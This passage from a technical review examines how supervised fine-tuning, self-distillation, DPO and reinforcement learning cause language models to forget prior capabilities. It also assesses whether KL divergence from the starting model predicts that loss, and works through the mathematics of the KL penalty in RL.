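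These results make it hard to argue that on-policy data are necessary for learning without forgetting, but they support the more modest claim that on-policy training tolerates a wider range of settings. When Joshi and colleagues raised the learning rate, self-distillation went from mild to catastrophic forgetting over a wider range of learning rates than SFT did on all three tasks. Beyond that transition, it also lost less than SFT, especially on tool use and the bar exam. They didn't vary the learning rate for GRPO, so this evidence covers only self-distillation.

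Even with a more tolerant method, developers still need to measure retention. When the researchers chose the settings for self-distillation by bar-exam score alone, the model gained another 0.1 points on the exam and lost another 3.1 elsewhere. On-policy training also takes more computation than SFT, because the model has to write answers as it trains. Joshi and colleagues estimate that self-distillation takes about 1.9 times as much, and Shenfeld and colleagues estimate about 2.5 times. For a task like chemistry, a developer could use the extra computation to try a second learning rate for SFT instead. The extra computation is easier to justify for a task like the bar exam, where none of the SFT settings the researchers tried led to both good learning and good retention.

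## Preference training and the losses inside reinforcement learning

RL had a reputation for damaging prior capabilities before anyone compared it carefully with SFT. The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) described a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with SFT and then with RL, using rewards from a model of human preferences. People preferred its answers, but RL lowered its scores on public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. The InstructGPT paper called this an alignment tax, a loss of other abilities that comes from training a model to behave as people want.

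Ouyang and colleagues reduced the alignment tax by mixing pretraining text into the RL updates, an early use of replay with real data from earlier training. The model then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still trailed it in reading comprehension and translation. Bai and colleagues found in the same year that the tax mainly affected small models.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Yong Lin and colleagues, 2024) also found forgetting after this kind of training, and reduced it by averaging the model's weights from before and after RL. Averaging has worked less well in later tests on other kinds of training. When Harmon and colleagues mixed even a small share of the starting weights into a coding model and a reasoning model, both got worse. They suspect the weights had moved too far apart to average well. Thede and colleagues took models fine-tuned on legal data and merged them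 with their starting models. The merged models forgot less but lost some of their legal skill.

### SFT compared with DPO

DPO also trains on preferences, but without RL. Thede and colleagues compared it with SFT on their seven models, in law and in medicine. The SFT data had 60,000 examples and the preference data 126,000, and each run lasted one epoch. SFT did the most damage in both domains and in all three groups of CapTrack tests.

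The gap between SFT and DPO was wide for many abilities. After legal training, the Llama models' reasoning scores fell by 8.2% with SFT and 1.2% with DPO. SFT also made some models refuse requests with missing information, and the Gemma models' compliance with such requests fell by 54.9%. However, DPO lowered multilingual scores by about 9% and made the Llama models 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

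Running DPO after SFT recovered part of the loss. The Llama models' loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and their answers' coverage of relevant material rose from 14.1% below its level before fine-tuning to 4.8% above it. SFT may only have hidden these abilities. But 60% of the preference data were general examples, so the models could also have relearned some of the abilities during DPO.

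The main comparison between DPO and SFT doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the two methods used different data. Thede and colleagues ran DPO again under matched training conditions. Its average loss was between 2.4% and 2.7% with or without matching, compared with 12.7% for SFT, so the difference in data probably explains little of the gap.

Matched conditions still don't guarantee updates of equal size. The DPO loss gives a pair of answers less weight once the preferred one is well ahead. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to about a quarter of its initial value when the gap in log-probability has grown by 20 nats. SFT keeps raising the example's probability until every token in it has a probability close to 1. AdamW's rescaling offsets some of this difference. The researchers also used one fixed training configuration and didn't tune the learning rate for each model. Joshi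 and colleagues showed how much SFT's forgetting depends on that rate.

Thede and colleagues also trained the mid-sized models on legal data with GRPO. Average forgetting was similar to DPO's, but some models became less reliable at following instructions than they did with DPO.

### Forgetting at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues compared publicly released models with the models they were built from. This shows what common recipes do in practice, though the recipes differ in many ways at once:

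| Stage | Examples | Forgetting | Improvement on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or maths | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate, worse for maths models | Weak |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate, worst in culture and knowledge | Substantial in maths |
| Reasoning training of a raw model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | Mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and large in culture | Large in maths and logic |
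| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | Very low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner, INTELLECT-2 | From very low to high | From very low to moderate |

The starting model has the clearest effect on the gains. A raw model gets many questions wrong because it doesn't respond to them properly, so almost any training that teaches it to answer produces large improvements. An instruction-tuned model already has those improvements. Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of reasoning training on raw models comes from better instruction following.

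The amount and variety of data also seem to matter for models that could already follow instructions. A few passes over a small reasoning dataset caused little forgetting and little improvement. With large datasets, the OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix, forgot less and gained more than the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code. But the coding models often answered with a number when the test required a letter, so part of their loss came from using the wrong answer format.

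The reasoning results pool SFT and RL because Harmon and colleagues saw similar behaviour from both. RL usually caused less forgetting in controlled comparisons, but the two findings are compatible because the released models also differ in data, starting point and amount of training. One of the worst cases was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model trained with GRPO. After training, it performed worse in many categories and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

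### When RL damages other abilities

Stronger evidence that RL can cause forgetting comes from models that process images as well as text. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on three tasks: giving the moves for a route through a grid (Navigation), answering multiple-choice questions about medical images (MedBookVQA), and solving multiple-choice visual puzzles (Puzzle). Each run lasted 600 steps. They also measured ten other sets of scores, covering maths, documents, charts, counting and general questions about pictures.

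They focused on the benchmark that fell furthest. After GRPO on Navigation, the smallest model's average score rose by 0.4%, while its accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell from 82.5% to 49.1%. This table shows the results for GRPO with weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The last column gives relative losses:

| Target task | Model size | Starting accuracy above chance | Accuracy after RL | Largest loss on any benchmark |
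|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 2 billion | 3.5 points | 70.8% | 40.5% |
| Navigation | 4 billion | 27.6 points | 93.4% | 1.2% |
| Navigation | 8 billion | 28.7 points | 89.7% | 15.0% |
| MedBookVQA | 2 billion | 26.9 points | 94.7% | 31.4% |
| MedBookVQA | 4 billion | 27.3 points | 95.8% | 25.0% |
| MedBookVQA | 8 billion | 21.6 points | 99.5% | 8.1% |
| Puzzle | 2 billion | 1.3 points | 82.2% | 24.8% |
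| Puzzle | 4 billion | 5.0 points | 88.2% | 25.8% |
| Puzzle | 8 billion | 6.3 points | 90.8% | 28.5% |

The 4-billion-parameter model lost about a quarter of its score on one benchmark after GRPO training on MedBookVQA or Puzzle, but almost nothing after training on Navigation. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, it lost 36.0% after MedBookVQA and 38.9% after Puzzle. In absolute terms, these losses were between 10 and 23 percentage points across both algorithms.

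Picking the worst of ten results exaggerates small losses. If random error in each benchmark had a standard deviation of 3%, an unchanged model's worst result would show a loss of nearly 5% on average. But noise can't plausibly explain losses of 25% or more. Kumar and colleagues also repeated the Navigation runs on the smallest model with three random seeds and got similar results.

They explain the differences partly by what the model could do before training. The 4-billion-parameter model started with an accuracy of about 27.5% on both Navigation and Puzzle. Random guessing almost never produces a correct route but solves about 22.5% of the puzzles, so the model could already navigate to some extent but had almost no skill at the puzzles. In their view, RL only had to make the navigation skill more reliable, whereas it had to build the puzzle skill, which changed visual features that other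 tasks relied on.

The evidence for this account is weak. Across the nine runs, starting competence and retention have a correlation of 0.395, which Kumar and colleagues call strong. With nine points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that large, positive or negative, about 30% of the time. The same model also started as far above chance on MedBookVQA as on Navigation, yet it lost 25% on its worst benchmark after fine-tuning on MedBookVQA.

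To explain that case, they add that a model can memorise MedBookVQA. SFT reached 100% on it but only 23.9% on Navigation, below the starting score. RL might therefore have found shortcuts that damaged the model's vision. But high accuracy after SFT could also mean that the task is easy to learn from examples. They also suggest that the largest model lost 15% on Navigation because a bigger model has more directions in which to drift.

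Turning off weight decay reversed which of two tasks caused the larger loss. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 27.3% on its worst benchmark after training on Navigation and 14.5% after training on MedBookVQA. Starting competence was the same in both sets of runs, so it can't be the main reason for the contrast in the table. A better test would first teach a model some of the puzzle skill, then check whether RL on the puzzles caused smaller losses.

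The losses were much smaller in text-only models. Kumar and colleagues trained four of them with RL on arithmetic, medical terminology or search queries, and the largest fall on any benchmark was 7.2%. After GRPO on school maths, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 98.3% of harmful prompts, the same share as before. Training could cause serious damage when the task contradicted what the model knew. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators, for example, accuracy on ordinary school maths fell from 25.5% to 13.8%.

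Some of the losses in the image models may reflect a change in how the models answered rather than a loss of ability. On a test of locating items on a computer screen, the smallest model's score fell from 76.3% to 54.1% after GSPO on Navigation. The model had started to reason step by step where the prompt asked for a direct answer, and 22.1% of its answers hit the length limit, which could account for nearly the whole drop. The counting failures look more serious, because the model still reasoned fluently but described objects that weren't in the picture.

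The damage was also largely avoidable. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to GSPO that kept the model's predictions close to the starting model's on 1,280 sequences of random tokens. With this penalty, the largest loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across the nine combinations, and target accuracy was never more than 2 points lower than with GSPO alone. The models evidently had the capacity for both the old abilities and the new task. Weight averaging, the remedy from 2024, did less well in the one case they tested, Navigation with the smallest model. It cut the worst loss from about 28% to about 10% but lowered target accuracy from 78.7% to 71.5%.

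### Losses during a single RL run

A model can also forget parts of the target task during RL training on that task. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied models that lost solutions they had at the start or had gained earlier in the same run. They call this forgetting endogenous because the set of training problems stays fixed while the model changes, which alters the answers it writes and the problems it can learn from.

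In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a group of eight answers will all be wrong about 6% of the time. If its success rate falls to 1% while it learns other problems, the chance that all eight are wrong rises to about 92%. The model rarely produces a right answer to learn from, so it may never recover the solution.

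To measure this, Shen and colleagues estimated m(q, t), the chance that the model solves problem q in one try at checkpoint t. The unrecovered loss is how far the model has fallen from its best earlier result, averaged over problems:

$$F(t) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\max_{s \le t} m(q,s) - m(q,t)\right]$$

An ordinary accuracy curve hides this loss, because it shows only the net change.

The losses were often large. On competition maths, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would have gained 28.2 points of accuracy if it had kept its best performance on each problem, but it lost 17.5 of those points, leaving a gain of 10.7. Across eight combinations of model and task, the unrecovered loss ranged from 0.2 to 17.5 points.

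Taking the best of several noisy measurements overstates the loss, because a checkpoint can score highest by chance. Shen and colleagues correct for this by using half of the sampled answers to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to score it. With this correction, the loss on the training problems still grew substantially in maths but remained small in coding.

They also tested whether the changing stream of answers was responsible by saving the successful answers from RL runs and using them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order led to more unrecovered loss in all six settings. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on coding, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 points when shuffled. The answers were identical, so the order must have caused the difference. Training on the model's latest answers may keep each update small,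 but it doesn't stop the model from losing abilities it had a thousand steps earlier.

Shuffling is impossible during RL because the later answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored correct answers as the model produced them and added a small SFT loss on a sample of them at each step, favouring problems that the model rarely solved. This table shows the results in per cent, with unrecovered loss in percentage points:

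| Task and model | One try: start / RL / RL with replay | Within 64 tries: start / RL / RL with replay | Unrecovered loss: RL / RL with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 / 93.4 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 98.0 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 / 31.8 / 58.6 | 22.4 / 31.8 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 / 23.1 / 25.5 | 63.6 / 54.0 / 62.7 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
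| Maths, Llama-3.2-3B | 12.3 / 19.7 / 19.9 | 60.2 / 42.7 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 23.7 / 34.4 / 41.3 | 77.3 / 68.8 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2 / 63.0 / 65.2 | 84.8 / 70.3 / 83.7 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.4 / 66.7 / 67.0 | 85.8 / 80.0 / 83.5 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Coding, Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8 / 60.5 / 59.6 | 80.8 / 69.8 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of the eight settings. The exception was letter arithmetic, in which the model works out which digit each letter stands for in a sum. With ordinary RL, the model gained little accuracy that it could later lose, because it largely stopped improving within 150 steps. It had forgotten how to solve some problems and no longer produced any right answers to learn from. With replay, it kept learning and ended with almost twice the accuracy. Replay also added answers to every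 step, so some of its benefit may come from the extra training.

RL raised one-try accuracy in every setting, but in maths and coding it lowered the chance of finding a right answer within 64 tries. This can happen when a model becomes more reliable on problems it often solves but loses those it solves only occasionally. If one-try accuracy on a problem falls from 5% to 0.1%, the chance of success within 64 tries falls from 96% to 6%. Replay restored most of the loss, though success within 64 tries still ended slightly below its starting level in all six maths and coding settings.

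Success within 64 tries can also come from guessing. In the logic puzzles, the solver has to work out which of three to seven people always lie, so each puzzle has between 8 and 128 possible answers. Random guessing would solve about 78% of the test puzzles within 64 tries, slightly more than the starting model's 76.4%. Some of the decline in maths could also be a loss of lucky guesses, especially where the answer is a small whole number. The coding results are better evidence of lost ability, because a program has to pass a set of tests, which is hard to do by guessing.

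Someone who asks a model a question once benefits from higher one-try accuracy, even if the model has lost some rare solutions. Losing them matters more to a developer who samples many programs and keeps one that passes the tests, or who plans another round of RL. Replaying correct answers from the target task can help preserve rare solutions, but Shen and colleagues didn't test whether it also protects abilities outside that task.

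## Distance from the starting model as a predictor of loss

Training intensity, data and objective might all affect forgetting in the same way, by changing how far fine-tuning moves a model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a law of this kind. They measure the distance as

$$D_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

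where π₀ is the starting model, π is the fine-tuned model and τ is the set of prompts from the target task. If the law holds, two fine-tuned versions of a model that have moved equally far have also forgotten equally much, however they were trained. RL would then forget less than SFT only because it moves the model less. The measure would also be very convenient, because a developer could estimate forgetting without testing any prior capabilities.

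Distance from the starting model could explain the effect of model size only if large and small models lose the same amount of capability when they move the same distance. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between learning and forgetting at three model sizes, but they didn't compare the sizes at equal distances. Springer and colleagues found that the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, which suggests that the starting model matters as well as the distance.

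### The digit experiment

Training hundreds of language models with RL would cost too much, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the law on their small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. They first trained it on that task and on classifying pictures of clothing, using 500 images for each task. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

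Any digit of the right kind, even or odd, counts as a correct label. In the first round of training, the researchers chose among them at random, so the network learned to spread its probability across them. They then compared several kinds of fine-tuning:

- GRPO, with and without a KL penalty
- SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit labelled 1
- SFT with even digits labelled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits labelled 1 or 5
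- SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions

The experiments used 15 learning rates with two schedules and one or two epochs. They produced about 500 results per method, including those from checkpoints saved during training.

The methods had different tradeoffs between digit accuracy and clothing accuracy. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL, the results for RL and SFT fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two arbitrary ways of labelling the digits also produced different tradeoffs but the same curve.

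The last method in the list tests the law more directly. If the starting network, given a 4, assigns a probability of 0.18 to each even digit and 0.02 to each odd digit, the correct labels closest to its output assign 0.2 to each even digit.

SFT on these labels gave the best tradeoff, better even than RL, as the law predicts. That doesn't prove that KL is the cause, because labels close to the network's predictions also produce smaller gradients, which could reduce other kinds of change.

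### Rival predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues therefore tested other measures of change on the digit task, fitting a quadratic curve to each:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL, averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
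| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by effect on the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity, two versions | 0.52 and 0.55 |

The researchers conclude that no other measure predicted capability loss nearly as well as forward KL, but reverse KL came close. The experiment gives good reason to measure changes in outputs rather than weights, but much less reason to prefer forward KL to reverse KL.

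They also ruled out the idea that RL forgets less because its updates are sparse, meaning that they change fewer weights. In their runs, RL appeared to leave many weights unchanged only because the training program stored them in a 16-bit format that rounds very small updates away. With a 32-bit format, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed the same.

The researchers also compared the direction of the weight update at individual training steps with the direction that would raise the loss on clothing fastest. Updates that changed the digit predictions more, as measured by KL, also tended to point more towards higher loss on clothing. The comparison ignores the length of the update, so the result doesn't just reflect longer steps doing more damage.

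Weight changes were a poor guide to forgetting in language models too, as Joshi and colleagues found that neither weight drift nor training loss predicted catastrophic forgetting. They don't list KL on the model's outputs among their measures, so their result doesn't test the law. But their two tool-use runs with nearly equal target scores could test it well. If the law is right, the run that forgot far more should also have moved much further in KL from the starting model on tool-use prompts.

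### Weaker results in language models

For Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the fit's errors average zero. But the errors of an ordinary least-squares quadratic fit always average zero, so that average can't show whether the weaker fit comes from noise or from a missing cause.

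Chen and colleagues measured the same kind of distance in 18 fine-tuned models, using 100 evaluation prompts for each. Here are the losses on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the KL. Self-SFT trains a model on correct answers that it wrote before fine-tuning:

| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
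| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

Across all 18 results, the correlation between KL divergence from the starting model and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The correlation is stronger within each task, at 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Pooling the tasks weakens it because, for the same model and method, the KL on Countdown is at least 15 times as large as on the other tasks, without a matching increase in forgetting.

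Those higher correlations come mostly from the gap between GRPO and the other two methods. Between SFT and Self-SFT, the model that moved further forgot less in four of the six pairs, although one of those pairs differed by only 1.1 points. KL therefore separated RL from SFT well but ranked the SFT runs poorly, and a developer would need a warning more for the SFT runs.

The relationship between KL and loss also differs from one task to another. The Qwen model lost 14.0 points after Self-SFT on MMLU with a KL of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown with a KL of 34.9. At best, each combination of starting model and target task has its own curve relating KL to loss.

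The study of context distillation from February 2026 is less informative than its negative correlations suggest. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained chat models on new documents. One collection contained invented news that changed facts about the world, and the other contained biomedical text. They compared KL per token on the training data with losses in instruction following and maths:

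| Model | Training documents | Correlation with instruction-following loss | Correlation with maths loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on only six points, a limitation that Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.55, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The results neither confirm nor refute the law.

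Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a more telling counterexample in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. An evolution strategy trains a model without gradients. Each step adds random noise to the weights to make 30 variants, scores them on the task, and moves the weights towards the variants that did best. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with this method and with GRPO, then tested both versions on HellaSwag.

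With the evolution strategy, KL rose during training while the HellaSwag score fell, ending about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the score stayed stable across a wider range of KL. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Although weight change predicted loss poorly on the digit task, it was a clearer sign of loss than KL here. The evidence covers one small model and one test of prior capability, but it suggests that a kind of damage visible in the weights can fail to show up in KL on new prompts.

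### The circuit study

In May 2026, Rojas Nunez and colleagues reported that an RL model retained more prior capability than an SFT model even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger. They suggest that retention depends on preserving the model's internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together.

To find a circuit, the researchers took pairs of chemistry questions that differed in some detail, such as the molecule. They replaced attention heads' activity on one question with their activity on the other, and searched for a small set of heads for which this swap would switch the model's answer. This set contained 297 heads in the starting model, about 265 after SFT and about 296 after RL.

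The SFT circuit includes 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and the RL circuit includes 68%, but some of this overlap would occur by chance. The SFT circuit contains 46% of all the heads in the model, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit. The corresponding figure for RL is 51%. The SFT overlap is only slightly above chance, which could mean that SFT reorganised the circuit or that the search finds a somewhat different set each time. Running the search twice on the starting model would help distinguish these explanations.

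The study also isn't a direct test of the law. Rojas Nunez and colleagues say they measured KL on the retention tasks, whereas the law uses prompts from the target task. They also give no KL values. The circuits are for chemistry questions, so preserving them doesn't show that the model preserved its circuits for code or instruction following. The result gives reason to doubt that output distance fully explains retention, but it doesn't establish that circuits do.

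### Why new prompts can miss old damage

A little mathematics shows how two models can move equally far on new prompts and unequally far on old ones. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL on a set of prompts is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta$$

The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly the model's outputs on a given set of prompts respond to each possible change in the weights. F is different for the old and new prompts.

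In a hypothetical model with only two weights, fine-tuning changes the weights by a and b, and the KL is 2a² on new prompts and 0.5a² + 2b² on old ones. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, the KL is 0.5 on new prompts and 0.125 on old ones. Raising b to 1 leaves the KL on new prompts at 0.5 but makes it 17 times as large on old prompts, at 2.125, and no measurement on the new prompts could reveal this difference.

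Ordinary gradient descent would not change b in this example, because changing b does not affect the new task's loss. This may be why KL works as well as it does. An evolution strategy adds noise to both weights, so b can drift without affecting the score on the target task, which would explain the results of Abdi and colleagues. Most fine-tuning falls between these two cases. AdamW rescales each weight's step, so it can make fairly large changes to weights that barely affect the new outputs, and weight decay shrinks weights regardless of their effect on the outputs.

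Replay can also break the link between distance and forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained small English models to the same loss on Spanish with and without replay, and the models with replay kept much more of their English. If the law held exactly, replay would have to work by making the models' outputs change less on Spanish text. It more plausibly works by correcting the changes that harm English, which may not show up when distance is measured on Spanish prompts.

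KL can also rise without any damage. Switching from "x = 12" to "The answer is 12" raises KL, but the model may have lost no capabilities. Learning the task also raises KL, especially when it is averaged over the starting model's answers. For a model that starts out right half the time, going from 99% accuracy to 99.9% raises the minimum KL from 1.61 nats to 2.76, though the model's behaviour hardly changes.

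Forgetting also does not always increase as a model moves further from its starting point. In Ren and colleagues' reasoning experiments, scores outside maths collapsed by step 20 but later rose above their starting levels. The model had learned far more maths by then, so it had probably moved further than it had at step 20, yet it had lost less.

A single distance can't show which abilities a model has lost. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on the news documents cut Qwen2.5-7B's maths score from 49.9% to 24.5% and its instruction-following score from 80.7% to 65.8%, while its score on a test of multistep reasoning rose slightly. The largest losses were in skills the model had gained after pretraining. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between a skill's earlier gain and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth.

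Their explanation is that fine-tuning pulls a chat model back towards its pretrained version. Qwen3-8B's results fit this explanation, though unexpectedly its pretrained version did better than the chat model on one set of reasoning problems, scoring 56.5% compared with 47.4%. Fine-tuning the chat model on the news raised its score to 53.9%. If the explanation is right, the direction in which a model moves matters as well as the distance.

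### Using the measure

KL on new prompts should be most reliable for comparing runs that share a starting model, a target task and a training method, and differ mainly in intensity, because a larger step in roughly the same direction will usually cause larger changes in outputs on both the new task and the old ones. It should also work better when the new task relies on mostly the same parts of the model as the old ones.

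Estimating the distance from a sample of the starting model's answers to target-task prompts takes little compute. If one run in a sweep has moved much further than the others for the same target accuracy, it is worth testing more closely or dropping. A small distance doesn't prove that a run has kept its capabilities, and distances from different tasks or starting models aren't comparable.

*GFT* (2026), which proposes a training method intended to combine features of SFT and RL, uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. The paper also reports benchmark scores, and both measures show the most forgetting after SFT. Without those scores, the comparison would depend on KL being a reliable proxy across different training methods, and the evidence for that is mixed.

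Testing a few prior capabilities directly may be nearly as convenient as measuring KL on new prompts. Joshi and colleagues found that scores on most of their nine categories rose and fell together across training settings. They used the chemistry runs to pick three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful requests. On tool use and the bar exam, choosing settings with these three tests gave the same results as using all nine, for both SFT and self-distillation. The three tests could still miss damage to an ability unlike any of the nine, but they measure losses directly, while KL provides only indirect evidence of them.

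## The KL penalty

KL divergence predicts forgetting only roughly, but developers have long used it to hold a model near its starting point. In RL they subtract it from the reward, so for each prompt x, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here r is the reward for answer y, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The constant β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence between π and π₀.

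### The best model under a penalty

The divergence is itself an average over the model's answers, so the two terms combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The expression below the fraction line doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

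J then equals −β times the KL divergence of π from π*, plus β log Z. Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Chen and colleagues use this identity to describe RL as reverse-KL minimisation.

With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each right answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.5. The multiplier is about 7.4, so the right answers have a combined weight of 1.48, against 0.8 for the wrong ones. After rescaling, the model is right 65% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.47 nats.

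The penalised objective is then 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47, or about 0.41. An untrained model scores 0.20. A model that is always right must move at least 1.61 nats, so at this β it scores at most 1 − 0.5 × 1.61, slightly less than the untrained model.

Smaller values of β soon remove the conflict:

| β | Right answers at the optimum | Distance from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 nats |
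| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 nats |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.45 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 nats |
| 0.05 | all but about one in 120 million | 1.61 nats |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 1.61 nats |

At 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, so the penalty has almost no effect on the best achievable accuracy.

The KL penalty can still affect which right answers the model gives. Suppose the original model's 20% of right answers consists of "x = 12" at 16% and "The answer is 12" at 4%. With no penalty, every model that is always right has the same objective value, however it words its answers. With any positive β, the optimum keeps the original ratio of four to one. A model that always wrote "The answer is 12" would be 3.22 nats from the original model instead of 1.61. At β = 0.05, the extra distance would lower the objective by 0.08, as much as losing eight points of accuracy.

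The penalty also restricts learning most on problems the model rarely solves. At β = 0.2, a model that starts with a 20% success rate can reach 97%, but one that starts at 0.1% can reach only 13%.

Comparing β between studies is risky because its effect depends on how each study scales its rewards and computes the penalty. The optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GRPO usually divides its advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which at 20% accuracy gives rewards 2.5 times as much weight relative to β. Programs also differ in whether they sum or average the penalty over an answer's tokens.

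Real models probably also move further than the table's minimum distances, because a network can't adjust each answer separately. If learning a task shifts the wording by 0.05 nats at each of 600 tokens, the total is 30 nats, and even a β of 0.01 subtracts 0.3 from a possible reward of 1. A small β can therefore slow learning even though it barely changes the ideal result.

### Which text the penalty covers

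In RL, the penalty normally applies to the model's answers to the training prompts. It protects other abilities only if the updates that damage them also change those answers.

The hypothetical two-weight model from the discussion of distance shows how this can fail. Fine-tuning changed its weights by *a* and *b*, which moved the outputs by 2*a*² on new prompts and by 0.5*a*² + 2*b*² on old ones. A penalty measured on new prompts doesn't depend on *b*, so no value of β can stop *b* from drifting. A penalty measured on old prompts pulls *b* back strongly and restricts *a* only a quarter as much as the new-prompt penalty does, which leaves more freedom to learn the new task.

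The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al., 2022) compared a stronger KL penalty with added pretraining text as ways to reverse the losses on public benchmarks after RL. The RL runs already had a KL penalty on the training prompts. Even at 100 times the usual weight, the penalty didn't fully restore reading comprehension, and strong penalties greatly reduced the reward. Mixing in pretraining text reversed more of the losses and reduced the reward much less. The pretraining text exercised the old abilities directly, but it also involved a different kind of training, ordinary next-token prediction.

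Four years later, Kumar and colleagues reported a similar contrast in their image models. Every baseline, including GRPO with a KL penalty, lost at least 36% on some benchmark in its worst case, while their random-token penalty kept the worst loss below 10%. Besides the text, the two methods differ in their RL algorithm and their measure of distance. KL ignores how similar tokens are in meaning, so replacing "big" with "large" can raise the penalty as much as replacing it with "Tuesday". The other measure compares the average position of the predicted tokens in the model's own space of word meanings, where switching to a synonym is usually a smaller change.

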